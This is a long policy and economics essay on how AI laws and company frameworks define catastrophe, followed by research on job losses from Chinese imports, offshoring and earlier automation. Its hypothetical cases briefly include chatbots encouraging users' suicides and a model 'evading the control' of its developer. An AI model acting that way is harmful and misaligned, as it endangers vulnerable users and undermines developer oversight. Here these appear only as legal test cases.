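OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company wrote for its own purposes, sets a far higher bar than the document it owes to regulators, where the threshold is 50 deaths. The framework counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does hundreds of billions of dollars in "economic damage". OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

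OpenAI's thresholds for action are based on what a model can do in three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself), not on casualties. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it can give someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the Critical level if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process without people once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, and also during development for a model at the Critical level.

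A danger must meet five conditions to be on this list. There must be a plausible way for it to cause harm, and a way to measure whether models are approaching that point. The harm must be severe, impossible to bring about with the tools of 2021, and "instantaneous or irremediable". OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead deal with manipulation through its terms of service and by monitoring how people use its models. Fortune also reported that OpenAI might release a model with critical risks if a rival had already released a similar one.

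An OpenAI model has since crossed one of the thresholds. In August 2026 OpenAI saw early signs that its upcoming model Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one stage of training and says the company needs an approach that goes beyond its current framework. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company released Astra with stronger protections on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical.

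Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used nearly the same figures, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. It counted only devastation that an AI model directly caused and that would not have happened otherwise, a much stricter causal test than California's. Versions from 2024 and 2025 relied, as OpenAI does, on capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction.

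### Three cases

Suppose three cases each involve a model large enough for the rules to apply. In the first, someone uses the model to make a pathogen, releases it once, and 60 people die. In the second, employers who bought the model lay off a million people over two years. In the third, 60 people in different places kill themselves over two years, each after long conversations in which a chatbot encouraged them to do it.

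| Definition | Pathogen kills 60 | A million layoffs | 60 separate chatbot deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Yes, if the help was expert-level | No | Almost certainly not |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably | No | Arguable |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Too few deaths, but the model would probably cross a threshold | No | No |
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | Too few deaths | Very unlikely | Too few deaths |

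California's drafters clearly had the pathogen case in mind. The deaths may be weeks apart, but they all arise from one release, and help with a biological weapon is first on the list. The case could still fall outside the definition if the model had only repeated what a library book explains equally well, because the exception for public information would apply. And if the attacker had released the pathogen in two cities a month apart, killing 30 people in each, a lawyer could argue that there were two incidents, neither of them big enough. SB 1047 would have avoided that argument, but it would have raised the question of whether 60 deaths are "mass casualties".

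Sixty deaths are far fewer than the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of harm. But a model that could guide an amateur through making the pathogen would already be at the High level, so OpenAI would have had to install safeguards before anybody died. A threshold based on capability can therefore cover a danger that the definition of harm alone would miss.

The layoffs fail every part of SB 53's test for a catastrophic risk. Some of the people who lose their jobs may die sooner as a result, but not in a single incident. Their lost income is probably not "property", which the statute defines only as "tangible or intangible property". Even if a court counted future wages as property, it would still have to find a single incident among thousands of decisions by thousands of employers. It would also have to find conduct that the law lists, and a system that assesses insurance claims under a manager's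 supervision has not attacked anyone, stolen anything or escaped human control. The law would therefore still not cover layoffs if legislators deleted "single incident" or added lost pay.

OpenAI's phrase "economic damage" is broader. If a million people each lost $60,000 a year and stayed out of work for four years, they would lose $240 billion, which is enough to be severe. The remaining conditions are harder to meet. A deep recession can put a million people out of work without any AI, so the outcome is hardly new. It also isn't clearly irremediable, since governments can pay benefits and people can find other jobs. How well those remedies work is a question of fact, but the framework more or less assumes the answer.

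Under the EU's definition, a lawyer could reasonably argue that a million layoffs are a negative effect on society as a whole. But the Code of Practice does not name job loss among its four risks, so a company could probably leave it out of its assessments without much fear of penalties.

The chatbot deaths are the hardest case. They meet SB 53's threshold of "more than 50" but not its "single incident" requirement, because each death has its own date, place and history. The law's list of conduct is another obstacle. Deliberately encouraging a suicide is a felony in California, but it is not normally murder, which is the only form of killing SB 53 lists. It also seems strained to say that a chatbot that ignores its maker's rules about self-harm is "evading the control" of its developer, since a model that gives a bad answer has malfunctioned rather than escaped.

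SB 1047 might well have covered these deaths. It included any crime in the state's penal code that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, as well as aiding or soliciting such a crime, so encouraging suicide would have counted. The remaining dispute would have been whether 60 deaths in 60 places are mass casualties. European rules could plausibly cover the deaths as harm to public health or as harmful manipulation. The AI Act also has a separate duty to report serious incidents, which include the death of one person if an AI system led to it "directly or indirectly".

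### Why the triggers are narrow

The findings at the start of SB 53 say that intervention should be "targeted" and should avoid burdening smaller companies that are behind the frontier, but they don't explain the single-incident rule. The law also directs state officials, when they propose updates to the definition of a frontier model, to prefer tests that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can check. Both suggest why a drafter would want a narrow definition of catastrophe too.

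One reason is that a model's role is easier to prove in a single attack. Investigators can obtain the attacker's conversations with the model and ask experts whether the answers made a difference. For a million layoffs, they would have to separate the model's effect from the effects of interest rates, falling demand and managers who wanted to cut staff anyway, and repeat this for every employer. For each of the chatbot deaths, they would have to examine the person's illness, family and circumstances.

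Companies also need to know in advance what the law requires of them. SB 1047's catch-all would have left them to guess which harms a court might later find comparable to a biological attack, and they could have been penalized for guessing wrong about a model they had already released. This argument is weaker against adding a catch-all to SB 53, because vagueness matters less in a law that only requires companies to publish a plan.

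The most persuasive reason, and I think a decisive one for layoffs, is that a developer can do more about some harms than others. It can test whether a model helps amateurs make pathogens, and train it to refuse. It has no comparable test for whether a model will put people out of work, except whether the model does useful work well and cheaply. The developer could reduce that risk only by making the model worse at the work or refusing to sell it to employers, and no legislature has asked for either.

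This reasoning is harder to apply to chatbots. A developer can test and change how a model responds to someone who talks about suicide, and the developer also has records of the conversations. The single-incident rule therefore excludes a harm that developers are in a good position to prevent.

### Harms without an owner

Critics of narrow definitions worry about the harms they leave out. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. A danger that builds up slowly, or that nobody has learned to measure, may be just as serious, but no team at OpenAI has to measure it or stop a release because of it. A similar objection to the laws is that each layoff or death is too small to count as a catastrophe, and nobody is responsible for the total.

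The reply is that other laws and programmes already deal with these harms. Labour law governs dismissals, unemployment insurance and welfare support people who have lost their pay, and product liability lets people injured by defective goods sue the makers. SB 53 and RAISE both provide that their duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing rights or remedies, so a harm that is not "catastrophic" may still be illegal and expensive. OpenAI (2026) makes a similar division in its public policy agenda, which puts frontier models and the protection of young people under "Safety" and the transition for workers under "AI resilience in a changing world".

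The reply is fairly good for chatbot deaths. Families have sued, and two weeks after enacting SB 53, California enacted SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots. It requires operators to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and allows people harmed by violations to sue. These remedies are imperfect, and most lawsuits come after someone has died, but a legislature did recognize the harm and assign responsibility for it.

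The reply is weaker for layoffs. Product liability does not cover them, because a system that does a clerk's job accurately is not defective. The main federal law on mass layoffs, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, has its own single-incident rule. It requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice, but generally only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs within a short period. An insurer that cuts twelve claims assessors would not have to notify anyone under the act. Employers could eliminate a million jobs without giving notice, by cutting a dozen at a time or not replacing people who leave.

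Some politicians have tried to close this gap by collecting information. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they laid off substantially because of AI, and how many vacancies they left unfilled for the same reason. The department would publish the results. New York had already added a question about automation, in March 2025, to the form employers use to give notice of mass layoffs.

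Both measures rely on employers to say why they cut a job, and employers have reasons to misstate the reason. A company that fears bad publicity can blame weak demand, while one that wants to impress investors can credit AI for cuts it would have made anyway. The Hawley–Warner bill would at least count unfilled vacancies, which mass-layoff notices miss, but it would not require developers or employers to help the people who would have been hired.

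## What did outsourcing do to the workers who lost their jobs?

Laws and company policies that leave layoffs out of their definitions of catastrophe more or less rest on the assumption that people who lose their jobs recover. Economists have tested that assumption on workers whose jobs went to other firms (outsourcing) or other countries (offshoring). Foreign competition can also displace workers without either, as when an American factory closes because a Chinese one undersells it, and the best evidence comes from such cases.

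### The China shock

American imports of goods from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, after adjusting for inflation, while American exports to China had reached only $57 billion by 2007. China had opened its economy to private business and foreign investment, and it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Between 1991 and 2007, the share of working-age Americans with a manufacturing job fell from 12.6% to 8.4%. Economists call the effect of these imports on American jobs the China shock.

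Most economists had expected the damage to be spread thinly. If furniture factories closed around Hickory, North Carolina, the workers would move to other towns or trades and compete for jobs there. That might lower pay slightly for less-educated workers everywhere, but a former furniture worker in Hickory would end up little worse off than a shop assistant in Houston.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, tested this by comparing places. A comparison of the whole country before and after can't separate Chinese imports from everything else that changed in those years. The three economists therefore divided the mainland into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties within which most people travel to work, and calculated how exposed each zone was:

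exposure = sum over all industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × rise in Chinese imports in that industry) ÷ number of workers in the zone

Suppose imports of furniture rise by $10 billion and two zones have 50,000 workers each. One zone has 2% of the country's furniture jobs, so its share of the imports is $200 million, or $4,000 per worker. The other has 0.1% of the jobs, so its share is $200 per worker. If the first zone then loses many more jobs than the second, imports are a likely cause.

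Imports can also rise because Americans want more of something. A boom in demand for mobile phones could increase imports and American jobs at once, which would make the imports look harmless. To avoid this problem, the economists predicted each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from China's sales to eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If China suddenly sold much more of a product in all those countries, it had probably become better at making it. The economists could not completely rule out that automation had weakened the same industries in every rich country and allowed China to sell more. But a different method, based on how China's exports performed relative to America's, gave similar results.

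The economists compared a zone more exposed than three-quarters of the others with one more exposed than only a quarter. Between 2000 and 2007, manufacturing employment fell by 4.5% more in the more exposed zone, the share of people with any job fell by an extra 0.8 percentage points, and average weekly earnings fell by an extra 0.8%. Many workers had stopped working, whereas the theory predicted that they would spread out across the country.

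### How many jobs?

Published totals for job losses differ because they cover different years and kinds of jobs. *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) estimated a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs of all kinds between 1999 and 2011. MIT's *Q&A* with Autor gives 2.4 million by 2011, including 1 million in manufacturing. Many of the rest were at suppliers or local businesses whose customers had less to spend.

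*How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2025) gives a larger figure for manufacturing, 1.5 to 2 million jobs lost to trade with China from 2000 to 2007 alone. That is hard to reconcile with the same essay's claim that China caused about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing jobs in those years. American manufacturing lost roughly 3.4 million jobs over the period, and a quarter of that is less than a million, so the smaller figure seems safer.

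The national totals need more assumptions than the local results do, because comparing places shows how much worse Hickory did than a town with no furniture industry, but not whether trade with China also raised or lowered employment in both.

### Places recovered, and many workers didn't

Chinese imports stopped gaining market share around 2010, so researchers could study whether the damage lasted. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) followed the same zones to 2019 and found that it largely had. About 86% of the net loss of manufacturing jobs was still reflected in a lower overall employment rate. Few people had left, apart from immigrants and Americans aged 25 to 39. Zones with few college graduates or a narrow range of industries did worst. Areas hit hard by the Great Recession of 2007–2009 regained much more of their lost employment, whereas coal-mining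 areas had still not recovered decades after coal began to decline.

The data in the 2021 study showed how many people in a zone had jobs, but not whether they were the same people over time. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau records that follow individual workers from job to job. The table shows the extra change since 2000 in a zone whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a meaningful but not extreme difference. The first three rows are percentages of the zone's working-age population in 2000.

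| Extra change since 2000 | By 2010 | By 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing jobs | −0.8 | −1.4 |
| Other jobs | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| All jobs | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| Share of working-age people with a job (percentage points) | −1.4 | about −1 |

By 2019 the exposed zones had more than replaced the jobs they lost, but a smaller share of their people were working because the population had grown faster than employment. The new jobs were mostly in hospitals, schools, shops and restaurants, and about two-thirds of the net job growth was in the worst-paid third of the national earnings range. Women, college graduates, immigrants and young US-born Hispanic people took a large share of the new jobs. Many of the new workers were children in 2000.

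People who had been working in manufacturing in 2000, by contrast, became less likely than similar workers elsewhere to take a job in another zone, perhaps because their houses had lost value, their relatives lived nearby or the other towns they knew were in the same trouble. More of them left manufacturing for other local work, and many who had been in well-paid industries moved to worse-paid ones. Even among those who kept a manufacturing job in the same zone, middle earners became less likely to rise into the top third.

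In 2010, these workers' employment rate was about one percentage point lower than that of similar workers elsewhere, and most of that gap had closed by 2019. The best-paid third had nearly caught up. The lasting losses were mainly in pay and prospects, and they were worst for people who had earned the least to begin with.

Much of the adjustment also fell on people who never lost a job and so don't appear in layoff counts. According to Autor and colleagues, 56% of the long-run fall in manufacturing employment came from fewer young people entering the sector.

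### Families and votes

Children in exposed areas became more likely to live in poor, single-parent households. *When Work Disappears* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2019) traces this partly to young men becoming less likely to marry when their employment and earnings fell relative to women's.

Exposed areas also became more likely to elect Republicans from the right of the party, often in place of moderate Democrats. Researchers have found similar shifts to the right in Germany, France and Italy. The tariffs of 2018 and 2019 raised prices without bringing back manufacturing jobs, but voters in the communities they were meant to protect still became more likely to support Donald Trump in 2020. Leaving displaced workers to wait for the economy to adjust therefore seems politically risky, because the political effects reached people who had not lost anything themselves.

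### Who gained?

Americans also got cheaper goods. In *What are the Price Effects of Trade?*, Jaravel and Sager (2019) estimated that consumer prices fell by 1.91% for each percentage point of the market that Chinese imports gained. In their summary of the work, the average household's purchasing power rose by $1,500 a year between 2000 and 2007. They put the total benefit to consumers at about $400,000 for each job displaced. Part of this benefit came at the expense of the owners of American companies, since prices fell mainly because those companies cut their profit margins to compete.

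Trade also created jobs through exports. *US exports and employment* (Feenstra, Ma and Xu, 2019) compares the jobs created by growth in American exports with the jobs lost to imports between 1991 and 2011. Its preferred estimates were a net gain of 379,000 jobs when comparing industries and a net loss of 68,000 when comparing commuting zones, with wide uncertainty around the second figure. Together, they suggest that trade had little effect on the total number of jobs, in contrast to the estimate of 2.4 million lost. The disagreement is mostly about what to count. Someone who loses a job making sofas does not get it back when a firm in another state hires an engineer to make aircraft parts.

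If the gains were as large as $400,000 a job, the winners could have compensated the losers and still come out ahead, but mostly the losers weren't compensated. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the main federal programme for workers displaced by trade, offered temporary support. In exposed areas, spending on disability insurance rose more than thirty times as much as spending on that programme, according to Autor and colleagues. Most people who go on disability insurance stay on it until they retire or die, so it supports them without helping them back to work.

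Cheaper goods did not make up for the losses everywhere. In their 2021 paper, Autor and colleagues assumed that lower prices saved everyone 1.25%, a high estimate, and still found 82 zones, with 6.3% of the population, where average real income had fallen. Using the much smaller gains that standard trade models predict, they found 223 such zones, home to nearly a third of the population.

### The offshoring wave that didn't come

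Office workers seemed likely to be next. In the mid-2000s, fast internet connections let companies send accounts, medical scans and customer calls to countries with lower wages. To estimate how many American jobs could follow, the Princeton economist Alan Blinder rated each occupation by how easily someone abroad could do it, then added up the workers in the occupations with high ratings. In *How Many US Jobs Might be Offshorable?*, Blinder (2009) concluded that 22% to 29% of American jobs were, or within a decade or two would be, "potentially offshorable". Blinder and Krueger used a household survey in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability* and got about 25%, whether they asked workers about their own jobs or had trained coders judge them.

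Blinder said he was not estimating how many jobs would move, but many people read his figure as a forecast. A decade later another economist, Adam Ozimek, checked what had happened. Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019) quotes a press account of the results. Of the 26 occupations that Blinder had called highly offshorable and Ozimek had data on, fifteen grew and eleven shrank, and altogether they lost fewer than 200,000 jobs in ten years. Data-entry work declined, for example, while the number of actuaries kept rising. Ozimek's report, EIG's *Overboard on Offshore Fears* (2023), found no link between how offshorable a job was and how likely it was to disappear. Offshorable jobs had instead become more likely to be done from home by people living in the United States.

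Total employment in an occupation can grow even while thousands of people in it are laid off, and it might have grown faster if no work had gone abroad. Ozimek's check also provides little information about pay. But its results are consistent with an estimate by Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler, whose work Autor and colleagues cite, that outsourcing services to China and India between 1996 and 2006 had minimal effects on American workers' employment and earnings.

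Imports damaged the towns that Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied, yet most of the office jobs on Blinder's list survived. The two studies used "exposure" to mean different things. Autor, Dorn and Hanson measured imports that had already taken customers from American factories, while Blinder measured which jobs could technically be moved abroad. Before moving a job, an employer has to find that the foreign worker is cheaper after paying for training, supervision and mistakes, that clients will accept the change, and that the law allows it. Employers often found that at least one of these conditions wasn't met.

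Most published figures on how many jobs are "exposed" to AI are like Blinder's. They rate tasks by whether a model could do them or help with them, so they give an upper limit on near-term job losses rather than a forecast. A high rating may even mark the jobs in which AI helps people most, much as many people in the jobs on Blinder's list benefited from the move to remote work.

### Deaths after a layoff

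Losing a job may lead to an earlier death. In *Trade Liberalization and Mortality*, Pierce and Schott (2020) studied the change in American trade policy in 2000 that removed the threat of sudden tariff increases on Chinese goods. Areas more exposed to the change had a larger rise in fatal drug overdoses, specifically among white people. The result held after they accounted for existing trends in mortality and for state laws on opioids and health care. The deaths also rose as the local job market worsened and more people claimed disability insurance. But the study compares areas, so it can't show whether the people who died had lost jobs themselves.

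Research on individual workers gets closer to an answer. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched Pennsylvania's quarterly earnings and employment records from the 1970s and 1980s to federal records of deaths nationwide from 1980 to 2006. It compared the death rates of men who left a long-time employer during large job cuts with those of similar men who had not been displaced.

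The restriction to large cuts matters because poor health can cause people to lose their jobs. A simple comparison of unemployed and employed people would therefore attribute to unemployment some deaths that illness would have caused anyway. When a steelworks lays off half its workforce, most of those workers don't lose their jobs because of illness. Managers may still have tried to keep their healthiest workers, so the method reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. However, an earlier version of the paper reports that the results held after extensive controls for such selection.

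In the year after the men lost their jobs, their death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. The effect then shrank quickly, but twenty years later their yearly risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher. *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, the earlier version by Sullivan and von Wachter, estimated that death rates were 15% to 20% higher over the first twenty years. A man who lost his job at 40 would lose about a year and a half of life if an increase of that size lasted for the rest of his life.

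Suppose 100,000 workers lose their jobs, and 400 of them (0.4%) would normally die in a year, a plausible rate for middle-aged men. A rise of 50% to 100% in the death rate would add 200 to 400 deaths in the first year. If the normal rate stayed at 0.4% for twenty years, about 8,000 would be expected to die, and a rise of 15% to 20% would add another 1,200 to 1,600. The true number would probably be higher, because death rates rise with age.

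The added danger to each worker is small. The chance of dying in the first year rises from 4 in 1,000 to between 6 and 8. But the 200 to 400 extra deaths among all the workers are several times the 50 casualties that California's SB 53 requires for a catastrophe. Laying off between 12,500 and 25,000 such workers would cause 50 extra deaths within a year. These deaths would still not count under the law, because they don't result from a single incident. A coroner couldn't identify the victims either, since 400 of the 600 to 800 workers who die would have died anyway.

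The calculation shouldn't be applied to everyone who is laid off. The Pennsylvania men had held steady jobs for years, often in shrinking industries, and American workers commonly lose their health insurance along with their jobs. A 26-year-old programmer who changes employers every two years already has a much lower death rate and probably has less to lose from a layoff. The effect might also be smaller in a country with public health care and generous unemployment pay.

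### Why recessions can lower the death rate

Other research seems to contradict this. In *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000), Christopher Ruhm found that American death rates tend to fall when unemployment rises. In *Lives vs. Livelihoods*, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found the same for the Great Recession, when mortality fell more where unemployment rose more.

The studies compare different groups. Sullivan and von Wachter compared men who lost their jobs with similar men who kept theirs. Ruhm and Finkelstein compared whole populations, in which most of the people who die in any year are old and don't have jobs. A recession can help those people because there are fewer trucks on the road and factories run shorter hours, which means cleaner air and fewer crashes. Finkelstein and colleagues think reduced air pollution was an important part of the explanation for the fall in deaths.

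In a hypothetical state of 10 million people, 90,000 die in a normal year. If 100,000 workers lose their jobs in a recession, the earlier calculation implies at most 400 extra deaths among them in the first year. If the slowdown also lowers the death rate in the rest of the population by half a percent, about 450 fewer people die in that group. Total deaths would then fall slightly, even though the layoffs killed up to 400 people.

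Pierce and Schott found some evidence of both effects in an earlier version of their study. Counties more exposed to trade had more suicides, especially among white men, but fewer fatal heart attacks. Suicide is also a regular exception to the general fall in deaths that researchers find during recessions.

Job losses from AI might not bring the same relief. Air pollution falls in a recession because the economy produces less. If companies replace staff with software and produce as much as before, the pollution continues, and the displaced workers could bear the extra risk without any offsetting benefit to their neighbours. But job loss does less lasting harm in a strong economy, because other employers are hiring. Nobody yet knows which effect would matter more.

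### How far does AI resemble offshoring?

The work AI can do looks much more like the jobs Blinder called offshorable than the jobs lost to Chinese furniture imports. AI can take on work whose inputs and outputs are text, speech or data, and people with degrees do much of that work. Some obstacles that kept offshorable jobs in the United States are also lower for AI. An insurer that wants to send its claims to Manila has to find a contractor, train the staff and manage them across a twelve-hour time difference. It has less to arrange if its software supplier adds a claims-reading system to a product it already uses. The insurer must still check the results and answer to regulators and angry customers when the system is wrong, so Ozimek's finding is still a reason to be cautious about any forecast based on exposure alone.

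AI could spread faster than Chinese imports did. China's share of American spending on goods took sixteen years to rise from 0.6% to 4.6%, and that growth required new factories, ships and suppliers. An AI developer can offer a better model to all its customers on the same day, although they may take years to reorganise their work around it. The labour market adjusted to the China shock largely as older workers retired and young people went into other kinds of work, which takes decades. If AI caused the same number of job losses in five years, far more of them would fall on people in the middle of their careers.

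AI's effects will probably be less concentrated in particular places. Nearly every American city has claims assessors, bookkeepers and programmers, so fewer towns would lose their main employer and the businesses that depend on it. If a bookkeeper in Columbus loses her job, the local hospitals and restaurants may still be doing well, but that may not help her much if the jobs they offer pay less, as the new jobs in places like Hickory usually did. Places with many graduates coped best with the China shock, but that advantage may not protect them this time if AI mainly affects graduates' work.

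Autor, whose research documented much of the damage from trade, does not think AI has to repeat it. *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024) argued that good tools could let people without elite training, such as nurses, do some of the work now reserved for doctors and other highly paid experts, which would make their work more valuable instead of replacing it. Chinese imports offered furniture workers no such benefit, and whether AI does will depend on how employers choose to use it. There is a case for helping workers who lose out either way. In 2021, Autor and colleagues criticised American policy for tying aid to the cause of a layoff, since losing a job is presumably just as damaging whether the cause is imports or technology.

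The workers most at risk may be in India and the Philippines, which took on much of the office work that did move abroad. Millions of people there now answer calls, maintain software and process forms for foreign clients. To send the work abroad, those clients had to break it down into written procedures that a stranger could follow, which also makes it easier to automate. AI might help some outsourcing firms win business, for instance by letting their staff work in more languages. But the industry is clustered in a few cities, including Bengaluru and Manila, and a rapid loss of contracts there could resemble what happened in Hickory more closely than anything that happens to American office workers. American layoff figures would not include these job losses, because a bank in Ohio that cancels a contract with a call centre in Manila has not laid off any of its own staff.

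## What did earlier waves of automation do to work?

Automation eliminates jobs that offshoring would only move to another country, and for two centuries people have worried that the jobs would eventually run out. So far they haven't. Economists who say this usually mean that the total number of jobs recovered. The people who lost their jobs don't necessarily recover too, as the China shock in trade showed.

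### How a machine can add jobs or remove them

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt takes design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and either people or machines (including software) can do each of these. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. It also makes the product cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines can't do (the productivity effect). New tasks that people do better than machines also appear, such as database design after computers arrived, and these bring workers back in (the reinstatement effect).

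The total that employers pay their workers, called the wage bill, is the average wage W multiplied by the number of workers L. It also equals value added Y (roughly, sales minus the cost of materials) multiplied by labour's share of it, s:

W × L = Y × s

Automation raises Y and lowers s, so the wage bill can go either way. To see where s comes from, arrange all the tasks along a line of length 1, from those that suit machines best to those that suit people best. Let I be the position of the last task that machines do, and N the position of the newest task. In the simplest version of the model,

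s = N − I

Automation raises I, and new tasks raise N.

Suppose an industry has 1,000 workers who each earn $60,000 and together do 60% of the tasks. A machine takes over a sixth of their work, which lowers labour's share to 50%. The table shows what might happen next if pay stays the same.

| | Before | Machine saves little | Machine saves a lot | Machine saves little, but new tasks appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
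| Value added | $100m | $105m | $130m | $110m |
| Labour's share | 60% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Wage bill | $60m | $52.5m | $65m | $66m |
| Workers | 1,000 | 875 | 1,083 | 1,100 |

The machine takes over the same tasks in every case. Employment falls unless value added grows by at least 20% or people get new tasks. In practice, part of the change would affect wages rather than employment.

Mediocre machines may be the biggest threat to workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo call them "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example, because it replaced staff without saving much or serving customers well. A highly productive machine does more to enrich the rest of the economy, which then hires more workers. Automating a badly paid job also tends to bring less benefit than automating a well-paid one, because it saves less in wages.

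For a whole economy, the calculation also has to include movement between industries and the way firms respond to changing prices:

change in wage bill = productivity effect + composition effect + substitution effect + (reinstatement − displacement)

The composition effect changes demand for labour when spending moves to industries that use more or less of it. Between about 1850 and 1870, horse-drawn reapers and harvesters helped cut labour's share of American farm income from 33% to 17%. But activity was moving into manufacturing, which used far more labour, and labour's share there rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. Total demand for workers grew while farms were shedding them. The substitution effect, which comes from firms adjusting to the relative prices of labour and machines, is usually small.

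Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated these effects for the United States since the Second World War. The table gives yearly rates. The composition and substitution effects account for the small remainder.

| Contribution to growth in the wage bill per person | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | +2.4% | +1.54% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Total growth | +2.5% | +1.33% |

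For forty years new tasks almost exactly offset automation, and then they stopped keeping up. Economists inferred this from income data because nobody observed the tasks directly. When labour's share of an industry's income fell by more than prices could explain, they counted the fall as displacement by automation. Weaker unions could also lower labour's share, so this method might mistake their effect for automation. The estimates are consistent with separate measures of automation across industries, which is somewhat reassuring.

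### The hand-loom weavers

Spinning machines at first made England's cotton weavers prosperous. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Families still wove the cheap yarn by hand at home, so the number of hand-loom weavers rose from 108,000 in 1788 to 240,000 in 1820. Many of the newcomers were former spinners. So far, this fits the hopeful version of the task model, in which automating one task creates work in the next.

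Allen (2016) explains in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that hand weavers' high pay made it worthwhile to replace them. The first commercially successful power loom, from 1803, was only about half as fast as a good hand weaver. It could compete because factories ran it for 12 to 14 hours a day and employed women at lower wages. If weavers had earned less, inventors would have had to build a much better machine before anybody bought one.

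Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that hand-loom weavers earned 240 pence a week in 1806, 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830. Yet there were still at least 200,000 of them in the early 1830s. Judged by employment alone, the trade would have looked stable, even though weavers were sinking into poverty and often working longer hours. Most had nowhere better to go, because factory weaving employed only about 11,000 people in 1820, many of them women and children, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to absorb a quarter of a million weavers. Some also refused to give up their independence for factory discipline.

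The power loom caused only part of the collapse in handloom weavers' pay. Britain had just 2,400 power looms in 1813 and about 14,000 in 1820, by which time pay had already fallen by more than half. Weaving was easy to learn, and the large number of people who took it up probably caused much of the early fall. The power loom then made a recovery impossible. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

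The economist David Ricardo told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind, and Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress was a likely reason.

### Half a century of slow wages

It is harder to say whether British workers in general suffered. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. On this account, the owners of capital took most of the early gains and reinvested enough of them to raise everyone's wages later.

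*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) disputes this with newer data. It finds that by 1820, after fifty years of famous inventions, output per worker had risen by only 16% and real wages by 12%. Wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, while the population was growing three times as fast as before. Crafts also measures wages against the prices of what British firms sold. Those prices, especially for exported cloth, fell relative to the cost of living, so labour became more expensive for employers even when workers could buy little more with their pay. By this measure, labour's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860, whereas Allen had found a steep fall.

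Crafts seems more likely to be right, because he uses price data that did not exist when Allen wrote. If so, the period is a poor example of machines moving income from workers to owners across a whole economy, though writers on AI often use it as one. But in both accounts, someone who started work in 1780 saw wages barely rise before old age, and nobody disputes what happened to the weavers. Slow wage growth may also have returned more recently. *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (Allen, 2021) reports that the average real wage in Britain and the United States was flat again after the 1970s, although output per worker kept growing.

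### The telephone operators

In 1920 American callers told an operator whom they wanted to reach, and she connected them by plugging a wire into a switchboard. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer. Over the next twenty years it installed dial equipment in exchanges serving more than half of the network, which let callers connect themselves. Cities switched at different times (Worcester, Massachusetts, in June 1930, and nearby Lowell in March 1939), so researchers can compare cities that had lost their operators with similar ones that hadn't yet.

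*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) covers more than 2,800 towns and smaller cities, 261 of which switched to dial telephones before 1940. After the switch, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50% to 80% almost at once. These jobs had employed about 2% of young, white, American-born working women, the group from which AT&T mostly hired. Yet young women who reached working age after the switch were just as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, often for less.

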